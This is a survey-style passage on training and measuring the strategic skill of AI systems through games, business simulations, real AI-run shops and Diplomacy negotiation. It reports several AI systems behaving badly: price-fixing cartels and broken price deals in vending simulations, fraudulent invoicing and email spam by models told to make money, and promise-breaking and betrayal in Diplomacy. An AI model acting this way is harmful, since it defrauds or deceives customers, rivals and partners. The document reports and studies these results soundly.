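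A solver still helps when the game is large, when small errors in how often to bluff add up over thousands of rounds, or when opponents can practise against the system. A planner that decides in 50 milliseconds can also handle far more auctions than a model that writes out its reasoning each time. The choice between reasoning and using a solver may become less important, since a general system that can write code could build a solver when it needs one.

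In a pay dispute, either approach depends on an estimate of how damaging a strike would be. A reasoning model's output may never include this estimate, but a solver can't run without a number for it. A hospital manager who sees −1 in the payoff table and knows that a strike would close two wards can change it to −3.

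## Training one system on many games

A poker solver helps a language model only with poker, and only while the model is calling it. Training the model on games might improve its judgement in situations that no solver covers. Several teams have trained language models this way, and the models got better at problems outside games. But most of those problems were in mathematics and logic, and training without games produced most of the same improvement.

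### One algorithm or one player

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm but trained a separate network for each game. DeepMind's Student of Games (2023) applied a single algorithm to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive, and it also learned each game separately. These systems show that one method can learn different games, but not whether learning one game makes a player better at another, because no single network learned two.

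DeepMind built XLand (2021) to train one agent on many games and then test it on new ones. XLand is a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates both the landscape and the players' goals, such as holding a certain object or staying out of an opponent's sight. After training on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, agents could make some progress in nearly every new game, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. DeepMind's next agent, AdA (2023), also had to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as which objects change when they touch. It improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did.

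SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is built on the language model Gemini. It watches the screen of a commercial video game and follows a person's instructions using a virtual keyboard and mouse. In two games absent from its training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, it completed more tasks than its predecessor. It could also follow instructions in new worlds generated by Genie 3, though Google DeepMind said it still struggled with long tasks. These results support the idea that varied practice prepares an agent for unfamiliar settings. But the tests measured whether SIMA 2 did what a person asked, such as finding a campfire, rather than whether it could outwit an opponent.

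### Self-play for language models

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves at three small text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources that they value differently. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. At the end of the game, the game program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw.

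The raw score would give too much credit to a player who starts with an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average score for each side of each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player at tic-tac-toe has recently averaged +0.4, a win counts as only +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who has averaged −0.4, a win counts as +1.4. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and its benchmark scores fell.

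Playing against a copy of itself also keeps a model's opponent matched to its own skill. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. But its scores on reasoning problems levelled off once it had found moves that worked on that opponent.

Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. This model had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions. Models with that further training gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 23.9 to 25.9, and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to reason rose from 60.4 to 61.8. Much of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain may therefore come from learning to use abilities it already had.

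Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach reusable habits of reasoning. For example, a Kuhn poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare two cases. Folding loses one chip and calling loses two, so folding is better. Late in training, such case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions to mathematics problems. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. Another language model produced these counts. The habits could have spread alongside the improvement without causing it.

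### Why several games

A model can learn only so much from a small game. Two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a draw gives little indication of which moves to encourage. Different games also exercise different skills. In SPIRAL, the model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig, an unfamiliar dice game, against models trained on only one of the other two training games. A model trained on all three had an average win rate of 59.5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six different games, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on one.

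Variety mattered less for the reasoning benchmarks. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 43.4 and produced about nine-tenths of the gain from training on all three games. MARSHAL, a similar system, also used three hand-written games but included cooperation as well as competition.

A game's score depends on who won, regardless of how good the reasoning was. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same three games as SPIRAL but also had GPT-4 grade the reasoning. It multiplies the adjusted game result by a grade from 0 to 1 for how abstract the reasoning is, then adds 0.2 times a second grade, from −1 to 1, for whether the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on. A win worth 0.6, with grades of 0.5 and 1, counts as 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. With grades of 0 and −1, the same win counts as −0.2, so training discourages the play that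 produced it.

The method raised the model's score on one mathematics competition from 10% to 20%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was three more correct answers. Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL for comparison. On another competition, their SPIRAL model scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas SPIRAL's developers had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. Results from models this small evidently vary a lot with the details of training and testing.

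Grading for abstraction may also discourage some useful strategic habits. In the paper's example of reasoning that deserves a grade near zero, a poker player folds because the opponent's bet "usually indicates strength". That is crude opponent modelling, and a negotiator who never drew such conclusions would do badly. The second grade partly makes up for this by rewarding adaptation to what the opponent does.

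### Writing and checking new games

The obvious way to get more variety is to have a language model write the games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *GAMESMITH*, giving GPT-5 three templates for games about placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards and trading resources. The templates' fixed code deals cards, hides what players shouldn't see and assigns rewards. GPT-5 writes only the parts that make a game distinctive, such as which moves are legal or which hand wins. In one new game, a player who completes a line loses, and in another, the hand with the higher median card wins.

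A faulty game can run without crashing and still train a system to play incorrectly, so GameSmith replays each game many times under controlled changes. For example, it swaps the opponent's hidden cards and checks that the player's view stays the same. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then writes its own version of the game from the rules, and GameSmith rejects the game if the two versions produce different results.

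To test these checks, the researchers planted 30 faults in the three original games, and the checks caught all of them. Only the comparison with an independently written version caught the fault that declared the loser the winner, because everything else about the game still worked. A different problem came up in a trading game in which every possible swap left at least one side worse off. Random players had traded, but players who were trying to win never did, so every game ended in a draw. The researchers added a check for that problem too.

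GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the final collection. Together with the three original games, they formed 29 families, and changes to rules, board sizes and wording brought the total to 336 variants.

Most variants come up only a few times in training, so SPIRAL's running averages become unreliable. GameSmith instead plays each chosen variant five times. To judge each result, it averages the other four, then averages that figure with a prediction based on how similar games have gone. If the other four results average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the expected result is +0.3, so a win, worth +1, counts as +0.7. GameSmith also adjusts for how good the player's position was at each move.

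### What GameSmith's numbers show

Training had two stages. Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then improved by playing against itself. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other copies of the smaller model on either Qwen3-32B's play in SPIRAL's three games or its correct solutions to mathematics, logic and spatial problems. All three kinds of training used the same amount of text. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

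| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | Three hand-written games | Generated games | Generated games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 17.0 points by learning from the larger model's play on generated games, and 15.3 points (90% as much) by learning from the larger model's solutions to ordinary problems. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, whatever its subject. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, far below its starting level.

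The remaining advantage of games is small. It appeared in three of the four models and was largest in mathematics, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.7 after training on generated games and 40.6 after training on non-game problems. This is surprising because competition mathematics made up 43% of the non-game material. The researchers point out that many of the card and trading games require arithmetic. The exception, Mistral-Nemo, did much better with non-game problems, and training on the three hand-written games made it slightly worse.

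The second stage, self-play, added another 2.4 points to the 4-billion-parameter model. That figure may slightly overstate the gain, because it comes from a selected point in the self-play run, whereas the earlier figures come from the end of training. Each of the twelve self-play runs took about 760 hours of processor time, compared with about 23 hours for each of the sixteen runs that imitated the larger model.

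Adding new families of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the average reached 62.3 after about 1,000 recorded games and then stayed flat.

### Improvement without an opponent

Indirect evidence suggests that games can improve a model's reasoning even without an opponent. SPADE, the later system from Liu and colleagues that writes its own practice environments, uses single-player puzzles with no hidden information. It rewards the model for writing puzzles that it solves about half the time and for which a hint makes a large difference. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of puzzles.

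A model can therefore gain a lot from varied, automatically scored practice without a rival. SPADE and GameSmith used different models and benchmarks, so comparing their results can't show how much an opponent adds. But both results could have occurred without the models getting better at handling other players.

### Negotiation and human opponents

SPIRAL measured success at negotiation and deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training games did not include Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to talk the other into choosing a false statement.

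| Qwen3-4B version | Simple Negotiation, games won | Truth and Deception, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Trained on Simple Negotiation | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 33.2% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary instruction-following version | 46.2% | 75.5% |

Training on tic-tac-toe almost doubled the model's success at negotiation, probably because it learned to follow rules, think before answering and give its answer in a usable form, rather than because it learned about bargaining. The same training raised its success at the dice game from 0.2% to 97.6%, which supports this explanation. The ordinary version of the model, which had general training to follow instructions, negotiated better than any of the game-trained versions. But the game-trained versions scored 4 to 8 points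 higher than it did at Truth and Deception, which is the best sign in these results that game training taught a social skill that general training had not.

GameSmith's wider range of games did not help further with negotiation. On new variants of the trading games, its final model won 48.7% of its matches against an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, and the model trained on SPIRAL's three games won 51.0%, a difference well within chance. These games also leave out much of what negotiation involves. Players choose a swap from a menu, or accept or refuse one, and never write messages to persuade each other. The player whose goods gained more value wins, so the game is zero-sum even when both sides profit from a trade.

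*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) did test a trained model with people. It used the bargaining game over books, hats and balls, with the scoring changed to make the game cooperative, competitive or something in between. After self-play, the model scored between 2.5 and 6 times as much with human partners and opponents as it had before training, which was possible only because its scores started low. The study shows that skill learned from playing against copies can carry over to humans in a small game. However, the model practised the same game that it later played with people, so the study did not test whether practice at dozens of other games would have the same effect.

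### Whether enough games would make a general strategist

One reason to expect general strategic skill from a wide enough range of games is that narrow-looking training has produced broad abilities before. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, describe predicting the next word as a compact game that has already taken models a long way towards general capabilities. They propose to continue with a growing series of short text games, each chosen to maximise

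(*qd* + *pb*) / *l*

where *q* is how much learning the new game improves play in the earlier ones, *d* is how much it teaches that they don't, *b* is how much it raises scores on outside benchmarks, *p* is the weight given to those benchmarks, and *l* is the length of the game's code. The argument rests on postulates, including that games of their type can stand in for any other course of training.

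GameSmith's gains from extra families of games fit this view. A model might not need to learn about people from the games, because its training text already contains a vast number of quarrels, apologies and bargains. Games also reward good actions, so practice could strengthen the link between belief and action, which Sobotka and colleagues found to be weak.

The counterargument is that the games used so far vary in only a few ways. All of GameSmith's games have two players, complete rules and directly opposed interests. Training on another card game with a new way to rank hands teaches a system nothing about holding an alliance together or arguing over what an agreement meant. Choosing games by formula wouldn't necessarily fix this, because if the outside benchmarks test mathematics, *b* will favour games that help with mathematics.

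Developers could write games with more players and mixed motives, and MARSHAL already includes cooperation, but supplying realistic players is harder. If a system plays more games against copies of itself, it could develop more conventions that people don't share, as seems to have happened in Diplomacy.

SPADE gives two further reasons for caution. Its model wrote nearly identical games when it had no outside documents to draw on, so generating many games does not guarantee variety. When the researchers trained it on office-like tasks with software tools instead of games, it improved by 13.9 points on the test most like its training tasks, but by only 3.6 on one that simulates customer-service conversations.

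How much game training helps a model deal with people depends largely on what limits the model. If a model negotiating for a hospital loses because it fails to think through what the union will do after a refusal, practice at almost any planning game could help. But tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker won't correct a tendency to misjudge what nurses will regard as an insult. GameSmith's comparison could be adapted to test this. People would bargain with one copy of a model trained on many games and another trained on the same amount of ordinary reasoning, without knowing which was which. If the game-trained copy reached better deals, the games would have taught it something about dealing with people that mathematics problems do not.

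## Measuring the strategic skill of general AI systems

GameSmith's benchmarks mostly tested mathematics and logic, so higher scores could not show that a model had become a better strategist. To measure strategic skill, researchers need games that the model has not memorised and that leave enough room above the best current score for a better player to stand out. The score also has to predict how well the model does in other settings, because skill at the test game matters little in itself.

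Fixed suites of well-known games usually fail the first two requirements. Kuhn poker has had a published solution since 1950, so a model can recall from its training text that the first player should bluff with the lowest card at most a third of the time, and choose the right move without reasoning about its opponent. Simple games also can't be used to compare players above a low level of skill. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players who can both force a draw will always draw.

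### Fifty card games that no model had seen

GENSTRAT, by Shadarevian and colleagues, avoids both problems by using a program to generate the games. The program randomly combines decks, hands, betting rounds, auctions and special moves into two-player zero-sum card games with hidden information. For example, one game uses eight cards, lets players risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and takes three points off a hand for each king. The program rejects games that run too long or strongly favour one seat. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, from which the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible.

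Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so good cards helped both equally. GPT-6 Astra finished 0.72 chips per game above the average model, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.64 and two Gemini models at 0.63. These four are too close to rank with confidence. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56.

The gap between best and worst was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games, or about 1.35 times after adjusting for their higher stakes. It grew most in games where the best action depends on what happens later in the deal. Models can therefore still improve on the test, and the program can generate harder games when they master the current ones.

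On the 27 games small enough to solve, the five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal against the equilibrium strategy, which is indistinguishable from breaking even. The three weakest models lost 0.88. In 99.1% of its decisions, Astra picked an action that was as good as any other against an equilibrium opponent.

However, the models hardly randomise, even though equilibrium play often requires it. The researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations that call for randomising, and Astra changed its answer in only 9% of those situations. An opponent who exploited this habit alone would gain 0.02 chips per deal against Astra and an average of 0.06 against the top models. These games are small, and the figures assume the model plays perfectly in every other situation, so they don't show that Astra is hard to exploit in general.

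Astra also lost chips by playing correctly against a weak opponent. In one three-card game, it worked out that the equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs with a jack. Llama always called with the queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against that card. A human would notice this after a few hands, but Astra had no memory of earlier deals. In a separate test, the players faced strategy programs written by three language models. Giving the players a description of the opponent's strategy raised their margins by 0.72 chips per game, and the strongest models then came close to the best possible reply. These models can use a habit they have been told about, but GENSTRAT does not test whether they can discover one over repeated play.

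### What the ranking predicts

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Shadarevian and colleagues used the 50 games to predict how models would rank on ten new games, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96.

They then built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market in which firms compete over several rounds, and a negotiation over a contract with four issues. Results in each game had a correlation of between 0.66 and 0.88 with the original ranking, and results for all six together had a correlation of 0.95.

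An obvious explanation is that better models are better at everything. To check this, the researchers used LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ranks of the ten models that played the new games look like this:

| Model | 50 card games | Six new games | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 |
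| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

LMArena rank has a correlation of 0.72 with each of the other two columns. A partial rank correlation asks how much those two columns still agree once LMArena has explained what it can. Astra is fifth on LMArena, so one would expect it to come about fifth in both sets of games, but it came first in both. Claude Fable 5.1 is first on LMArena and came only fifth in both. The partial correlation compares these departures from expectation across all ten models:

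(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72<sup>2</sup>) = 0.90

So a model that does better at the card games than its LMArena rank suggests also tends to do better at the new games. But the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are only ten models and some affect the result much more than others. Astra and Fable account for about two-thirds of the agreement, and without them the figure for the other eight falls to about 0.69. The 0.90 also comes from an extra check. The test specified in advance used only three of the new games and gave 0.98.

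I think this is good evidence that the card games measure something LMArena doesn't, but not much evidence of how large the difference is. LMArena is also a weak control, because people vote for answers they like. The ability to reason through long problems could explain a model's results in both sets of games, so a control based on difficult mathematics would be a stricter test of whether strategic skill is separate from that ability.

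In the negotiation game, the card-game ranking correlated more strongly with a model's own earnings (0.82) than with the total value the two sides created (0.54). The ranking may therefore predict who gets the larger share better than it predicts who finds a deal that suits both. Every player was a language model, so the result doesn't show how the models would bargain with people, which separate experiments have tested.

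### More players and less time

GENSTRAT's games have only two players. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) tested models on a four-player game that lasts 50 to 60 turns. Players bid for animal cards, collect sets of four, and make each other offers with money cards placed face down. Some money cards are worth nothing, so an offer of three cards may be a bluff.

Seven low-cost models and three simple hand-written programs played 242 games. One program tracked every public event and estimated each rival's remaining money. It ranked above six of the seven models, although they received the same information. Only Gemini 3 Flash was clearly better than all three programs, winning 73% of its games in the main comparison. Weaker models bid money they didn't have, bid against themselves, and started trades when they had no money. These were mostly bookkeeping failures, and a single deal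 of cards barely tests bookkeeping. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so stronger ones might avoid these mistakes.

Time pressure changes the ranking even more. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them command identical small armies on a hexagonal grid, where each side could see only what was near its own units. Models could think for as long as they liked in turn-based games, but in real-time games the battle continued while they thought.

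| Model | Turn-based games won | Real-time games won |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 23% | 73% |

The opponents differed between the two modes, so ranks are easier to compare than percentages. Nine models played in both, and the correlation between their two rankings is about −0.07, so a model's rank in one mode barely predicts its rank in the other. The two versions of Qwen3-30B show why. In a separate comparison, the ordinary version got more of its commands wrong but took 492 actions per game, while the reasoning version took 95.

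Speed depends partly on hardware, and Li and colleagues credit some of GLM-4.6's success to fast servers. A model that reasons well but slowly could therefore improve at real-time games on faster hardware without becoming a better strategist. The turn-based result is the relevant one for a trade negotiator, while the real-time result is relevant for someone choosing a model to bid in rapid online auctions.

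### Running a business in simulation

Running a business takes months and has no rule book, but a simulated business still has a definite score. In the best-known test, from Andon Labs, a model manages a simulated vending machine by finding and emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking.

Early models sometimes broke down completely. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the vending machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it sent an emergency email about "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

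Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the task harder. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. The best models work steadily all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

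These scores could be much higher. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result, though this figure doesn't come from a person taking the test.

A high balance can also come from conduct that would be illegal in a real business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in a version with competing vending machines, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a later run, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Both models acted strategically, but the simulation has no competition authority or angry customers to penalise them.

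A rising score also doesn't mean that models beat simpler methods. *AutoVend* (2026) tests models on a network of vending machines, where every restock requires a paid visit. Four of the five models did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules.

### Running a business with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had models run real shops. In the first phase of Project Vend in 2025, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, and staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

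Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in a second phase with newer models and better tools. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so one was poorly placed to correct the other.

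Claudius also remained easy to fool. It accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the company's chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. People still had to stock the shelves and step in when the agents made such mistakes. At the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried to get free goods from it, the system ran out of money after ordering a PlayStation and a live fish.

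In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent named Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, and the lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired two employees but failed to schedule them, and the shop closed for three days. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put them up for sale. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports a $13,000 loss in the first weeks.

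In August, Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). New shops with high rents often lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a matching shop for comparison. The losses are therefore weaker evidence of Luna's ability than the forgotten shifts.

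Models did worse in a test that gave them no staff or premises. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them, and most of the models were idle most of the time. Three days is very little time to build an honest business, and this is one company's account of its own test. But these models had to find their own product, location and customers, all of which the vending simulation provides.

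### Forecasting and company simulations

Forecasting tournaments rule out memorisation, because the events being forecast have not happened yet. They also compare AI systems directly with people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular cup in which anyone can enter probabilities. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup, and an AI system won the cup in 2026.

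Metaculus rewards forecasters for doing better than the others. Roughly, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average for everyone else, and multiplies by 100. Someone who says 80% when the others all say 60% gains about 29 points if the event happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, that forecast gains 9 points on average, and if it is 60%, it loses about 10. Overconfidence therefore lowers a forecaster's score in the long run, but a single cup is short enough that a lucky gamble can help someone finish first.

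Winning a forecasting cup is impressive, but forecasting is only one part of strategy. A negotiator has to predict what others will do and then choose an action, which changes what they do next, whereas a forecast on Metaculus rarely affects the event. Sobotka and colleagues found that some models predicted an opponent well but still chose badly, so a good forecaster may not be a good player.

Tests of business strategy require a model to choose actions. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a 2024 Harvard Business Review article by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues, describes a test in which GPT-4o, students and senior bank executives ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the best humans on most measures, including profit, but the simulation's board of directors fired it sooner. It had tuned the company closely to current conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks such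 as a collapse in demand. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer models may not fail in this way. The result fits the distinction between small and large worlds, because the model did best while the set of relevant possibilities stayed the same.

### How far the measures agree

Newer models generally do better on both GENSTRAT and Vending-Bench 2, and GPT-6 Astra ranks first on both. It is the only one of GENSTRAT's twelve models in the top ten of Vending-Bench 2, which is too little overlap to calculate a useful correlation between the two benchmarks. No one has shown that a high rank on either predicts profit in a real shop.

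The results agree more about which tasks are hard. Frontier models play short games with complete rules almost perfectly, and AI systems can compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems have more trouble tracking money, stock and promises over a long period and dealing with people who deliberately mislead them. Some of this trouble comes from memory and tools rather than strategy. Claudius improved when it could see what it had paid for its stock, and a calendar could help with Luna's forgotten shifts.

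A test that predicts real strategic success would have to include people who look for the system's weaknesses and share what they find. It could pay participants to do this, use newly generated markets and negotiations with several players, and last for weeks. The score should count broken laws and broken promises as well as profit. Researchers would also need to commit to their predictions before seeing how the same systems did in real businesses, as Shadarevian and colleagues did before any model played the ten new games.

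Real vending machines are cheap enough for that last step, but the test would need many of them because profit depends partly on luck. Suppose yearly profit typically varies by $2,000 between similar machines and the better system adds $500. Researchers would need to randomly assign about 250 machines to each system to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A vending machine company could do this within a year. Researchers can't randomly assign 500 trade disputes, so they would have to test skill at those through smaller contests, such as negotiations over supplier contracts, and argue that the same skill decides both.

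## Negotiation and alliance-building

Bargaining is one of the easier strategic skills to measure outside games because companies negotiate thousands of supplier contracts. But negotiating well takes several abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

### Five skills in one negotiation

Suppose a hospital and its nurses are bargaining over pay and over how much notice nurses get of weekend shifts. Each side has 10 points to divide between the two issues according to how much they matter to it. The hospital gives pay 8 and shifts 2, while the nurses give pay 3 and shifts 7. If they meet halfway on both issues, each side gets 5 points. If the hospital gets its way on pay and the nurses get theirs on shifts, the hospital gets 8 and the nurses 7. Negotiation researchers call finding such trades "creating value" and getting a larger share "claiming value".

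To reach a deal with its nurses' union, a hospital has to know how much it values each outcome and work out what the nurses care about most. It also has to convince them that it will keep its promises about next winter's shifts. If the doctors have a union too, the hospital must decide which union to approach first. Next year's talks will depend on whether both unions still trust it.

| Skill | What Diplomacy tests | What it leaves out |
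|---|---|---|
| Valuing a deal | Judging what a truce or a joint attack is worth | Outcomes that have no agreed score, such as staff morale |
| Inferring interests | Guessing whom a neighbour plans to attack | Unfamiliar goals, since every player wants supply centres |
| Making credible commitments | Convincing others through words and moves | Contracts that a court will enforce |
| Choosing partners | Picking allies among six rivals, and switching | New parties who join midway |
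| Keeping trust | Holding an alliance together within one game | A reputation that lasts beyond the game |

A supplier who would gain £10,000 by delivering late has good reason to deliver on time if the contract imposes a £15,000 penalty. In Diplomacy, an ally who would gain by attacking risks only losing future help and angering other players. Keeping a partner loyal can therefore be harder in Diplomacy than in ordinary business.

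A Diplomacy player also needs nobody's approval to make a deal, whereas a union leader usually needs the members' approval. That constraint can help the leader. If the members will clearly reject a raise below 4%, the hospital employing them has to believe that the leader isn't bluffing when refusing 3%.

Bargaining and judging what things are worth are separate skills, even within a game. In the cattle-trading game that Müller and Müller used, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to paying the minimum needed to win a contested trade, but they finished ninth and seventh out of ten because they earned few points for the money they spent overall.

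### Language models in full Diplomacy

Cicero relied on a planner to choose its moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets an ordinary language model play the whole game, including the negotiation, without a planner or special training. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal moves, and gives the model a private diary and a record of its relationships.

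Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score adds the years survived, the supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. Surviving to the final year, 1925, with five centres scores about 30, and winning in 1920 with 18 centres scores about 48. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and the weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, 29.4.

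These scores show that general models can play the game, but not how they would do against people. The scores also depend on the instructions. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to attack more and explained how, its wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten.

Exchanging messages may not have helped o3, the best model. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from friendly players. However, the reported significance levels imply a standard error of almost 3 points for the difference between the two leads, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

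The researchers also had GPT-4o identify promises in eight games for each of four models and check them against the next set of orders.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

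Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a correctly written order, and the models often wrote such orders incorrectly. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason.

Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the most successful models in early games learned to lie and betray. The later scores don't show that betrayal helps. Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35%, but their scores were close, at 40.6 and 39.5.

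Other researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on the full game. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched such training runs for changes in behaviour. They found new strategic habits, role-playing, switches between languages, garbled output and bugs in the game software. Their study focused on detecting these changes, and it does not show whether the training made the models better at bargaining with people.

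### How models and people bargain differently

A December 2025 study by Li and colleagues sorted the negotiating tactics in Diplomacy messages into eight types: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. A language model labelled the messages from about 4,000 games between humans. All eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centres in the same game year, including rapport (0.20), apologies (0.18) and compliments (0.15). But players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, so it is hard to separate the effect of good tactics from the effect of writing more.

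The researchers then had three small models each write the next reply at 1,000 moments from these games. For each model, they compared the average number of times each of the eight tactics appeared per sentence with the human average. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 differed most, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models had trouble matching how people reassured each other and shared personal thoughts.

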